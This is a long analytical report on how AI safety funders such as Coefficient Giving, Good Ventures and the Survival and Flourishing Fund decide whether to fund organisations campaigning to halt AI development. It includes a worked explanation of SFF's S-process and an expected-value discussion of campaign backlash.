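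Moskovitz answered critics at length. He said he was cutting funding where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. He considered energy, attention and political influence scarcer than money, and he objected several times when people reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity.

He gave the example of his family's work in national politics, which made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in the work enough to accept that. He had also thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced, and would rather someone who felt strongly about it took over. He didn't say where a campaign to halt AI would fall between these two cases. Such a campaign would certainly attract political attention, so by his account, whether he would support one would depend on how strongly he believed in it.

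Moskovitz was open about how much he was overriding his advisers. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust the process by default, and he wrote that "I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." He also asked people to distinguish between Open Philanthropy and its staff, many of whom, he said, disagreed with him. Cari Tuna described the relationship differently in her 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, saying that she and Moskovitz invest in expert grantmakers and trust their judgement. Tuna may have been describing the usual practice and Moskovitz the exceptions, or the relationship may have recovered since.

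The 2024 decision could have hurt a halt organisation because of hostility to rationalists, even if nobody objected to a halt. Moskovitz thought that rationalists made room for fringe opinions by insisting on judging ideas separately from the people and views associated with them, and he did not want his money to encourage that. MIRI comes from the same circles as LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. However, there is no sign that anyone applied the policy to MIRI, and Moskovitz's later gift makes it unlikely that he had a lasting objection to it.

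Good Ventures relaxed some of these limits in October 2025. It became willing to fund work on digital minds again, and to consider a wider range of grants in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas. This implies that it had been restricting what Open Philanthropy could recommend within AI policy as well as outside it. Berger's update didn't mention campaigns for a pause. He played down the importance of the change, since other donors could by then pay for some of what Good Ventures would not.

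### Grants to neighbouring organisations

Coefficient Giving has no known grant to either PauseAI group, but this is not conclusive because it doesn't publish everything it funds. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* relies on its public grants and has no total for the non-public ones. Still, PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026, so a large undisclosed grant seems unlikely. It is also unclear whether either group ever applied, so the lack of a known grant doesn't show that Open Philanthropy turned them down.

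Michael Dickens, the donor who chose PauseAI US in 2024, suspected that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund policy groups that openly put the risk of extinction first, or groups that worked against AI companies. He treated Open Philanthropy's support for an organisation as weak to moderate evidence that he would not like that organisation's strategy. When a reader pressed him, he said that as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy had never explicitly ruled out any strategy.

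An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then pointed out that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to Palisade Research, which was also one of Dickens's five favourites. Palisade shows officials and the public what dangerous AI systems can do. Its demonstrations are useful both to halt campaigners and to people who want only compulsory testing. The grant suggests that Open Philanthropy didn't avoid everyone halt supporters admire, but it didn't pay for anyone to demand a halt.

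Two smaller grants went to Conjecture, a London AI company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, has campaigned for strict limits on superintelligence. It received $224,000 in 2023 for a technical safety programme and $223,000 in 2025 for a cybersecurity bootcamp, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Leahy's opinions evidently didn't disqualify the company from funding for other work.

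Open Philanthropy has also funded work aimed at large audiences. The same list includes three grants, worth $7.3 million in total, to Kurzgesagt, a popular science video channel. That is over twelve times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. But the Kurzgesagt grants are poor evidence about how Open Philanthropy would treat a campaign, because a popular explainer carries much less political risk than a protest outside an AI company.

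Open Philanthropy also gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 for general support. In *Future of Life Institute General Support*, which describes the grant, Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed with the institute's past work but had some reservations about the institute's plans. The grant came years before the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, so it is not evidence of support for a pause.

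### What Coefficient Giving asks applicants for

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, is the best guide to what it wants to fund in AI policy. It invited work on six subjects: technical methods for governing AI, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. It didn't mention pausing or slowing AI.

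Some of the preparation for a halt would clearly have fitted the call. A researcher could have proposed a way to monitor the world's AI chips, or studied how rival governments might reach and enforce an agreement. The call's examples of company policy included "red lines" for scaling up models and commitments to act if a system showed particular dangerous abilities. A treaty to stop AI development would need this kind of research, as would one that let development continue under inspection.

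Campaigning would have fitted the call much less well. The call was mainly for research and training, and it preferred researchers who worked with an established institution. It also allowed events, publications, various other projects and exceptional proposals on other subjects, so it did not formally exclude campaign groups. But its examples of policy work all involved developing or examining a proposal, not building public pressure for one.

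Several of the general rules would also have disadvantaged halt organisations, even if nobody had these groups in mind. Coefficient Giving usually starts new grantees at between $200,000 and $2 million a year, and said other funders should ideally fund smaller projects. PauseAI had been spending at most about $200,000 a year, so it would have had to request enough to double its budget just to reach the usual minimum.

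MIRI would have met a different obstacle, because Coefficient Giving sets a higher standard for general support than for specific projects and expects an organisation's plans to resemble what it has already done well. If the plans differ a lot, it advises the applicant to ask for project money instead. MIRI's move from alignment research to public campaigning is close to a textbook example of such a change, although by late 2025 it could have pointed to a bestseller as part of its record.

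These rules make sense for a large grantmaker with limited staff. They could exclude halt organisations even if nobody at Coefficient Giving disliked the idea of a halt, but they could also let a funder that did dislike it exclude those organisations without stating its objection. Nothing in the call shows which explanation is closer to the truth. Coefficient Giving did say in the call that many strong applicants would probably hold views quite different from those of its staff, and that the staff disagreed with one another on many points.

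Coefficient Giving expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing in 2026, but it planned to put more staff time into finding important gaps itself and less into this call. The change might help campaigns for a halt if a programme officer decided that public pressure was one of the gaps, but it also gives outside organisations fewer chances to make their own case.

### What its leaders have said

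Senior people at Coefficient Giving are worried about where AI is going. In May 2026 it published *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026). Rosenfeld, its deputy director for catastrophic risks, originally wrote the letter to explain to friends and family why the current trajectory worried him. Coefficient Giving shared it because it wanted more people to have such conversations. Campaigners want that too, but they would also call for a halt to AI development.

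The successes cited for Coefficient Giving tend to be technical. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), a profile of Berger, includes one example. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer hub Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two main outside groups, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start. Redwood is useful in a crisis partly because AI companies are willing to work with it, and they are much less likely to turn to a group that wants them shut down.

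None of this is an institutional position on a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it made its first grant to MIRI, has written about pausing AI, but under his own name.

Moskovitz has been more direct than the organisation. In a Stratechery interview recorded in October 2025, *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he described the effective altruists who want a pause as "just a particular subgroup" and added, "I'm not on that letter." He didn't say which letter he meant, but the most likely one is the 2023 call for a six-month pause. He then mentioned Yudkowsky's "very confident statements" and said Open Philanthropy's rhetoric had been more measured.

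In the same conversation he said he wanted AI development to go more slowly. He thought the technology was really dangerous, that very powerful systems might arrive soon, and that something pretty bad was going to happen. He argued that an accident would have a chilling effect on the whole industry, so companies would make faster progress overall if they slowed down. This is an argument for slowing down to develop powerful AI safely, which a company executive could accept. MIRI, by contrast, thinks no pace of development is safe with anything like present methods.

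Moskovitz was also disappointed with what his money had achieved in policy. He said most of it had got nowhere, and he answered complaints about a patchwork of AI regulations by asking whether there could be one first. He had sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but had no time to pursue the argument while running Asana, his software company. He stepped down as its chief executive partly to have more time for this. He did not say what the disagreements were about, so it isn't clear whether he was more or less sympathetic than the staff to strong restrictions on AI.

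### Moskovitz's $10 million

A few months after that interview, Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, cofounded by Yudkowsky, whose confidence he had remarked on. The gift was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI, and equal to more than two thirds of the general support it had given MIRI from 2016 to 2020.

In its announcement, MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name and mentioned neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. This suggests the money was his own gift rather than a grant that Coefficient Giving's staff had investigated and recommended. The staff may have advised him informally, but neither side has said so. MIRI did not give a reason for the gift or describe any conditions, and Moskovitz is not known to have explained it publicly.

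The gift is evidence against the view that Moskovitz personally keeps money away from halt organisations. He allowed the most prominent of them to publish his name and the amount less than two years after he told critics that he wanted fewer things to defend. If he once had a rule against supporting such groups, he no longer had one in early 2026.

It doesn't follow that he had come to support a halt. He might have wanted MIRI to continue its research on how governments could verify an agreement, or have thought its warnings were useful even if its main demand went too far. Open Philanthropy had reasoned similarly in 2016, when it valued MIRI's pessimism without sharing it. He may also have changed his mind over the winter.

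The gift is even weaker evidence of Coefficient Giving's position. By 2026 it was describing itself as an organisation for many donors, and more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures had asked to hear about AI grants it recommended. By giving in his own name, Moskovitz can support a controversial cause without needing its staff to agree or involving those other donors. He may have wanted to support MIRI without changing Coefficient Giving's position, or he may just have wanted to move quickly.

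The gift will also make it harder to tell how Coefficient Giving views halt organisations. If Coefficient Giving doesn't fund MIRI in the next few years, the obvious explanation will be that MIRI doesn't need the money. Whether it funds PauseAI, which does need money, would be a better test of its views.

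## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund decide, and how have halt organisations fared there?

SFF gives each evaluator a share of the money to direct, so an applicant needs only one strong supporter to succeed. That ought to suit a cause as divisive as halting AI. But of the roughly $72 million in grants that SFF and a sister programme recommended from late 2023 to 2025, only about $1.8 million was for halt organisations and individual halt campaigners. A single recommendation for MIRI made up nearly nine tenths of that $1.8 million.

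SFF is also a much smaller funder than Coefficient Giving. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, SFF made 89 grants worth $35 million in 2025, while Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants worth $400 million.

### From application to grant

An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first needs a speculation grant, a quick payment that SFF makes before the main evaluation. Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, decide who gets one. SFF says in its 2026 rules that speculators weigh its mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own judgement. Most of the money arrives within a month of approval.

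The speculation grant also guarantees that the main evaluators, called recommenders, can consider the application. In past rounds, more than 95 percent of the applications they evaluated had a speculation grant. A recommender can add an application that lacks one, but this is rare, so a group that no speculator funds has very little chance.

The main evaluation is the S-process (S for "simulation"). For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding already assigned. For example, the first $50,000 might keep a small group open, while the tenth $50,000 might only pay for a nicer office. A recommender can set the curve with a few numbers, such as the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless.

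An algorithm then turns the curves into grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described it as letting recommenders take turns directing a little money. On each turn, the money goes to the applicant whose next dollar of funding the recommender values most. That value usually falls as an applicant is assigned more money, so eventually another applicant ranks first.

The recommenders look at the results, vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them and revise their curves. They can keep doing this until the end of their last meeting.

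Tallinn evaluates the recommenders much as they evaluate applicants. He draws a curve for each, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar, so the recommenders he trusts most direct the most money. He can also adjust the final amounts or make grants that the process did not endorse. In 2023 the process produced a figure of $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at MIT, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million.

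The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed the procedure to favour strong support from one person over mild support from everyone. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) states that SFF generally favours whatever "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant they dislike, but this does not block it. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, was recommended for $667,000 in 2025 even though at least two Recommenders disowned the recommendation.

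### A worked example

Suppose three recommenders, Ann, Ben and Cho, each direct $100,000, and only two groups have applied. The numbers are the value each recommender places on a dollar given to each group.

| Applicant | Ann | Ben | Cho | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt group | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Research group | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A committee that averaged its members' scores would give all $300,000 to the research group, which averages 5 to the halt group's 3. If each recommender directs a share instead, Ann, who scored the halt group 9, gives it her $100,000, and Ben and Cho give the other $200,000 to the research group. The halt group gets funded even though Ben and Cho both scored it 0.

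In the real procedure, the value of giving a group more money falls as the group receives money. Suppose Ann's value for the halt group starts at 9 and falls by 1 for every $10,000 it gets, while her value for the larger research group starts at 5 and falls by 1 for every $100,000. She gives to the halt group first, then splits her money between the two so that the next dollar is worth the same to her in either place. If the halt group ends up with *h* thousand dollars, the research group has the other 300 − *h*, and the two values are equal when 9 − *h*/10 = 5 − (300 − *h*)/100. The halt group therefore gets about $64,000. Ben and Cho's support for the research group indirectly helped the halt group, because without it Ann would have valued the research group more and given the halt group less.

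Competition also matters much more in practice, because recommenders compare dozens of applicants. If Ann rated other groups at 10 until her $100,000 ran out, the halt group would get nothing, even though she thinks highly of it. SFF doesn't publish the curves, so an outsider can't tell whether a group that got nothing narrowly missed funding or was rated zero by every recommender.

Recommenders don't direct equal shares either. In 2024 SFF added two panels of three recommenders each to its Main Track of six. The Freedom Track focuses mainly on preventing concentrations of power, and the Fairness Track on using AI to help the disempowered. For 2025 SFF expected each new track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million, almost as much as the Main Track, and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. SFF hasn't published the weights behind these figures,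 but Tallinn presumably valued the Freedom Track's choices highly.

In 2024 SFF also brought back some averaging by adding an artificial recommender that uses the average of all the real recommenders' curves. In 2025 it allocated about a tenth of the money, including $676,000 to FAR AI, a research organisation that had received only $243,000 from the three tracks together. It allocated nothing to MIRI in 2024 or 2025. This is consistent with MIRI having a few strong supporters and little general support, though by 2025 MIRI had received so much from the Freedom Track that even a fairly favourable average curve might have given it nothing more.

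SFF's process also differs from the example in offering matching pledges, which it introduced in 2025. An applicant can ask for some of its money as a match and choose a rate between 25 cents and $4 for each dollar that outsiders give. The algorithm rates these requests more highly because they bring in other people's money. This favours an organisation with many supporters, as long as it can persuade them to give before the deadline.

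### The rounds from 2023 to 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has usually given more than it planned. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a total of $21 million for the round in the first half of 2023, against an estimate of $10 million. PauseAI had only just started then. The next round included grants by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that also got most of its money from Jaan Tallinn but used different evaluators.

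The table shows what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in later rounds for halt organisations and for two groups working on related problems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence can end in disaster. A group marked "None" was not on the published list, but it may have applied.

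| Recipient | Late 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | None | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| PauseAI | $20,000 | None | None |
| PauseAI US | $88,900, to its founder | None | None |
| Another moratorium campaigner | $30,000 | None | None |
| ControlAI | None | None | None |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $600,000 | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| AI Futures Project | None | $505,000 | $2,035,000 |
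| Whole round | $21.29 million | $19.86 million | $34.92 million |
| SFF's estimate beforehand | $9–21 million | $5–15 million | $10–20 million |

All three of the 2023 grants for halt campaigning came from Lightspeed. The largest, listed as funding for an AI moratorium movement, went to Holly Elmore. She received it as an individual, before she incorporated PauseAI US, and until then had been living on donations ranging from about $400 to $10,000. The grants were small, but they came when neither PauseAI group had much of a record.

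The Action Fund received about $3 million over the three rounds, more than all the halt organisations and campaigners combined. It was the largest recipient in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). So SFF doesn't avoid political work, and tax law doesn't prevent it from paying for lobbying. In 2023 Tallinn's money reached the Action Fund through Survival and Flourishing Corp, a sister company that handles some payments to non-charities.

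The 2024 round also gave $288,000, through the Main and Freedom Tracks, to the Center for AI Policy, which wanted the US government to be able to halt AI. Another $135,000 went to AGI Inherent Non-Safety, a project whose name suggests a more pessimistic view of alignment than most halt campaigners hold. SFF's recommenders were evidently willing to fund people who thought advanced AI might have to be stopped, but in 2024 they gave almost nothing to organisations whose main demand was to stop it.

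MIRI did far better in 2025. Its $1.6 million was the third largest recommendation of the round, behind those for the AI Futures Project and the AI Policy Institute. Most of the money was the matching grant in MIRI's fundraiser. The Freedom Track accounted for 97 percent of the $1.6 million, and none of the recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation.

Even so, it was less than 5 percent of the round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the 89 recipients and found that 86 percent of the money was for AI work. Neither PauseAI group was among the recipients.

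These lists leave out some of Tallinn's giving. A copy of SFF's home page on Longterm Wiki gives the total for 2024 as $41 million, but the main round and a separate round for AI hardware add up to about $24 million. Much of the rest presumably went out as speculation grants or through SFF's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. PauseAI US received money in one of these ways without appearing in the table, and other halt organisations could have too.

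### PauseAI US and the 2024 round

In November 2024, PauseAI US appealed for donations on Manifund because SFF's main round had given it nothing. It subtitled the appeal "SFF main round did us dirty!" The result surprised PauseAI US, which had already received several speculation grants and had not needed to do much fundraising. It had only enough money to last until the end of the year.

SFF doesn't seem to have replied publicly, and it doesn't publish reasons for leaving applicants out. Its rules allow recommenders to publish their own scores if they protect their colleagues' anonymity, but no recommender is known to have done so for PauseAI US.

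PauseAI US understandably expected more, since speculators whom Tallinn or his advisers trusted had approved of it more than once. But a speculation grant only guarantees that recommenders can consider an application. SFF warns applicants that past funding doesn't predict future funding, partly because the recommenders change between rounds.

PauseAI US got no recommendation from SFF in 2024. It is not on that year's list, and SFF lists recommendations even when an organisation's earlier speculation grants exceed them. The AI Safety Info project, for example, is listed with a recommendation of $47,000 and speculation grants of $60,000.

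At least one of the twelve recommenders probably doubted PauseAI US's approach. Scott Alexander, who objected to Michael Dickens's choice of the group, was on the Main Track that year. But one sceptic can't block a grant in the S-process. For PauseAI US to get nothing, every recommender must have preferred to spend the money elsewhere, unless Tallinn removed a recommendation at the end.

Competition was unusually strong. Benjamin Todd, another Main Track recommender, explained in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that SFF had gone well over its target because Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work. Right-leaning think tanks and rationalist organisations were among those looking for new donors. Todd guessed such groups could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field. He estimated that their funding bar in the SFF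 round (the minimum good per dollar expected of a grant) was 1.5 to 3 times higher than it would otherwise have been.

So PauseAI US was competing for Tallinn's money with larger organisations that had recently lost their main donor or had never been able to rely on that donor. Todd thought $19 million was still too little to fill all the funding gaps. The organisations he suggested to other donors included the Action Fund and its parent organisation, which he credited with some of the bigger successes in AI policy, but neither PauseAI group.

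Todd also named MIRI among the rationalist organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. He is well informed, but he said that the categories were his own, and MIRI's last known grant from Open Philanthropy was four years old by then, so this is weak evidence that the 2024 cuts covered MIRI. If they did, SFF became more important to MIRI than to an organisation that could still apply to both funders.

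The word "dirty" implies unfair treatment, and nothing public supports that. The complaint is more persuasive as a criticism of how unpredictable the procedure is. A round takes six to eight months, an applicant learns nothing about how close it came, and the next panel may contain different people. MIRI had enough savings to wait for a better year, whereas PauseAI US had only enough money for a few weeks.

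### What does Jaan Tallinn want?

Tallinn wants governments to restrict AI development. He cofounded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 pause letter. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the restrictions he wants his philanthropy to promote: certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees that can veto AI projects, and off-switches. It also lists constructive work, such as using AI to assist human intelligence and building controls into AI hardware.

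He is also an early investor in Anthropic, and he had mixed feelings about the company from the start. He was glad it cared about safety but worried that another competitor would speed up development, according to Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*.

His list of restrictions is close to halt advocacy but not identical to it. A government with a veto committee and an off-switch could stop AI development or let it continue under supervision. Organisations that want the government to have those powers fit his priorities very well, and those that mainly demand their immediate use fit less well, although nothing on the list rules them out.

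Many of the grants seem to fit Tallinn's views. A special SFF round in 2024 gave $4.1 million to research on hardware that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips. The Center for AI Policy wanted emergency powers of the kind Tallinn favours. He was also on the board of one of the main recipients, the Center for AI Safety, in December 2023, according to SCAI's conference profile *Jaan TALLINN* (2023).

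But his views can't explain all the differences between halt organisations. He was the largest donor to both Lightspeed and SFF in late 2023, and their applicants were similar. Lightspeed's evaluators gave $138,900 to people campaigning for a moratorium, while SFF's recommenders gave them nothing. The comparison isn't perfect, because Lightspeed decided first and SFF took its grants into account to avoid giving anyone too much. Still, $138,900 was hardly enough to fully fund three campaigns, so the choice of evaluators probably mattered.

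MIRI's improvement is harder to explain this way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and Nell Watson, an AI ethics researcher, were on the Freedom Track in both 2024 and 2025, yet its recommendation for MIRI rose from $54,000 to $1,561,000. The third member was anonymous in both years and may have changed. But MIRI's circumstances had changed too, as it was preparing a fundraiser, had just published a bestseller, and could ask for a matching pledge. The Freedom Track also had over four times as much money to direct as in 2024. Even a panel with the same opinions might therefore have given MIRI much more.

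Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were on the Main Track in 2025. The Main Track contributed only $46,000 of MIRI's grant, so their presence probably explains little of its success. SFF didn't say in its announcement whether they had to stay out of decisions about MIRI. Their presence apparently didn't help PauseAI or PauseAI US either, if those groups applied, perhaps because someone who wants AI development to stop can still think a particular campaign is a poor use of money.

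It seems most likely that Tallinn's priorities make SFF open to halt organisations and that the recommenders decide which of them get money. The procedure helps them by protecting a minority opinion on the panel from the majority, and without it MIRI would probably have received much less in 2025. It can't help a group that has no strong supporter on the panel. Tallinn could still fund such a group himself, as he did with Tegmark's group. Neither he nor PauseAI US has said that he has funded it himself since 2024.

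### New rounds in 2026

SFF planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Besides the three existing tracks, it set up separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach work that earlier rounds might have missed. It set up no round for slowing or stopping AI, so halt organisations still had to compete in the main round. SFF expected to announce the main results in September, but no list of recipients seems to have appeared by early December.

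Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, so PauseAI could no longer apply when it told donors in June that its money would run out in October. It could still request a speculation grant.

Oliver Habryka's new funder, Lightcone Commons, uses the same basic procedure but plans a round every three months. Its first round was due to recommend about $20 million in grants on 23 October, two months after applications closed. Lightcone Commons says that evaluators can recommend any organisation in the world, even one that hasn't applied, and that nobody can veto a recommendation. Donors see the recommendations before they commit any money, and each decides which evaluators to follow.

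Moskovitz is one of those donors. If an evaluator recommends PauseAI, he can pay part of the cost without asking Coefficient Giving's staff to propose the grant. If he declines, any donor who wants to fund PauseAI will have to pay a larger share.

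## What reasons do funders give for refusing or backing a halt campaign, and how strong are they?

The strongest reason for refusing is that a halt campaign might do harm, either by provoking a backlash or by leading to a badly designed pause. The low odds of success are a weaker reason, because even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify a lot of spending. There is little good evidence about how likely a backlash is, so funders who are equally worried about AI can reasonably disagree about funding a campaign.

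Most of the reasons on record come from individual grantmakers and donors. Asked why Open Philanthropy didn't seem to fund some of the main advocacy groups, an employee agreed that the organization had published less of its thinking than would be ideal. The employee said an increasingly adversarial environment limited how open it could be without undermining its partners' work, then gave some opinions, stressing that they were personal.

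### Is a halt too unlikely?

Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) is the fullest discussion by a senior grantmaker. He wrote it in a personal capacity and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Karnofsky estimated a 10 to 90 percent chance that misaligned AI would end up running the world if developers soon built sufficiently advanced systems on something like the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements to AI, on the algorithms behind them and on building more hardware for large training runs. The world might then spend decades either paused or moving ahead in small steps, and few halt organisations ask for more than that.

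But he thought it would be hard to build a big coalition for the pause he most wanted, because too few people agreed with him. Some found the risks far-fetched, some expected researchers to make enough progress on safety in time, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He still said in a footnote that at least someone should be campaigning for it, because the attempt would show how feasible it was to mobilise the public and what partial victories were likely. One reader replied that a man with so much influence over Open Philanthropy's money could be acting on such views through its grants.

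PauseAI answers the objection that a treaty is unlikely by arguing that its campaign can be useful without one. It says that an organised group of voters who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety policy, and that it asks for a pause because a movement needs one clear demand. This is a good answer to a funder who considers only the chance of a treaty, but it leaves open whether demanding a pause is the best way to win weaker policies.

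Another version of the objection concerns the danger rather than the politics. In the 2024 forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, the donor Marcus Abramovitch argued that PauseAI's premise makes sense only to someone who thinks extinction is extremely likely. Michael Dickens had already rejected that view. He thought rules that stifled the economy would be much less than 1 percent as bad as extinction, so taking extra time to write careful rules wasn't worth even one more percentage point of extinction risk. His argument depends on how much one values future generations, but it doesn't require MIRI's near-certainty of extinction.

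### Would a conditional policy be better?

Karnofsky also worried about what would happen if campaigners won only a partial halt. Researchers might move to countries that hadn't paused. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve chips and algorithms, so AI would advance suddenly when the ban ended. A law with many loopholes might drive out the most careful developers, so that mostly careless ones remained in the field.

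Participants in the debate over the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* discussed the possibility that progress could partly catch up with the old trend after a temporary slowdown. This would delay powerful AI but shorten the critical period just before it arrives. A defender of pausing replied that critics who assumed a temporary pause were attacking a straw man.

Karnofsky gave two tentative examples. He thought a US law with broad public support against training runs larger than those at the time would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first and no other countries showed signs of joining. He guessed that a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty, chips and algorithms kept improving, and the next party in power was likely to overturn it.

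Public support is a large part of the difference between those examples, and a campaign exists to build it. So his worry about partial pauses seems to be a stronger objection to a rushed deal with one administration than to a mass movement.

Karnofsky's preferred compromise was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company announces in advance which dangerous abilities would require which protections, and promises to pause if the protections aren't ready. People who think the danger is distant can accept this, because the company keeps working until the danger appears. Karnofsky hoped that wide agreement on conditional pauses would make good regulation easier to pass. He didn't think company policies were enough, and thought the eventual regulation should almost certainly be stricter.

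Some critics objected to the word "compromise" because the policy offered little to people who were more worried than he was. Others pointed out that a company pausing under its own rules would still face competitive pressure to decide it was safe to resume.

Three years later, Amodei (2026), the head of a company with such a policy, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. This suggests that conditional policies didn't settle whether companies should slow down. It doesn't show that the policies failed, because companies might have taken fewer precautions without them.

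Conditional rules also need someone to judge when a model has become too dangerous. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thought the state of the science made disputes over such decisions unavoidable, but he still wanted governments to be able to block a model. His group, the AI Futures Project, puts more hope in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors can presumably measure more easily than danger.

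The objection that a halt is premature has weakened over time. Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong.

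### What if a campaign backfires?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder could cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points by spending $10 million on research, or by 0.003 points by spending it on a halt campaign. The campaign would then be three times as effective.

That figure already accounts for the low odds of a halt. For example, the money might raise the chance of a halt by 0.03 percentage points, and a halt might cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 points. The campaign is then the better use of the money, even though it will almost certainly make no difference.

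Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the campaign does equal harm instead, perhaps by turning one political party against AI safety. Its expected effect is then 0.6 × 0.003 − 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0006 points, so research has the higher expected effect. In general, if the chance of backfiring is *p*, the campaign's expected effect is 0.003 × (1 − 2*p*).

| Chance that the campaign does equal harm | Expected cut in risk, in percentage points | Better use of $10 million |
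|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0030 | Campaign |
| 20% | 0.0018 | Campaign |
| 33% | 0.0010 | Equal |
| 40% | 0.0006 | Research |
| 50% | 0 | Research |

A funder who expected no backlash, but thought a halt three times harder to win, would also rate the two equally. In that sense the dispute is as much about backlash as about low odds. But low odds alone can't make a campaign worse than doing nothing, while a more than 50 percent chance of doing as much harm as success would do good can.

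The chance of backfiring at which the two options are equal also depends on the size of the harm. It is 22 percent if a backlash would do twice as much harm as a success would do good, and 44 percent if it would do half as much.

A fair comparison would also allow for research that backfires, such as safety work that makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. If research had a 20 percent chance of doing equal harm, its expected effect would fall to 0.0006 points, the same as the campaign's in the 40 percent case.

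This uncertainty is a reason to run a small trial first. If a cheap test could show whether a campaign would help or hurt, the funder could pay for the campaign in the good case and for research in the bad one. Ignoring the cost of the test, the expected effect would be 0.6 × 0.003 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0022 points, over twice what research alone would achieve. Karnofsky makes roughly this argument in his footnote. In practice, a backlash might take years to appear, and a campaign of 300 marchers might not provoke the reaction that one of 300,000 would.

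### What evidence is there of a backlash?

The Open Philanthropy employee thought that calling for a pause was popular with the public but might backfire with experts, and that policymakers were likely to defer to the experts. The employee was also very nervous about winning short-term victories with bad arguments, and said that Congress had already expressed concern about the rigour of the AI safety case. But the employee thought that demanding a pause might start a useful discussion of narrower rules.

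The same employee described what looks like the opposite of a backlash in Europe, where the Future of Life Institute had been willing to take controversial steps, including its 2023 pause letter. The employee said these steps started a public conversation and gave policymakers some background, which made their later talks with The Future Society, a more conventional policy group, more productive. The employee had doubts about pause campaigns, which makes the example more persuasive, but it is one person's impression, and the employee didn't explain how anyone had checked it.

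Abramovitch complained in 2024 that PauseAI's stunts made other AI safety advocates look less serious. When another participant asked for evidence, he linked to a video, which can show what protesters did but not whether officials then took anyone less seriously.

Scott Alexander's worry that campaigners might make AI executives hostile to safety is a little easier to check. In September 2026, three years after the 2023 letter, several of the most important executives endorsed a slowdown. This is evidence against a lasting backlash among company leaders, but it isn't strong, because they were responding to new dangers and might have endorsed a slowdown sooner if nobody had campaigned.

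Opponents have attacked the movement. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, presented the calls for a slowdown as a premeditated effort by a network of campaign groups, researchers and philanthropists. But such critics also object to mild regulation and its funders, so refusing to pay for halt campaigns doesn't necessarily spare a funder their criticism.

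PauseAI says that if the public came to see it as hostile to technology in general, it could recover, but slowly. It says an association with violence could be catastrophic unless it acted fast, so it promises to disown any group that advocates violence.

The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and nobody seems to have compared similar places with and without a halt campaign, so it isn't enough to tell whether the chance of a serious backlash is nearer 5 percent or 40 percent. Funders are making a judgement call whether they refuse because of backlash or dismiss the risk.

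### Does public opinion matter enough?

PauseAI says it often hears that public opinion has little influence over a decision like halting AI development. No large funder is known to have given this as its reason for refusing a campaign, so for now it is a reason that a campaigner attributes to others. Among donors, Dickens comes closest, with a tentative preference for persuading officials rather than the public.

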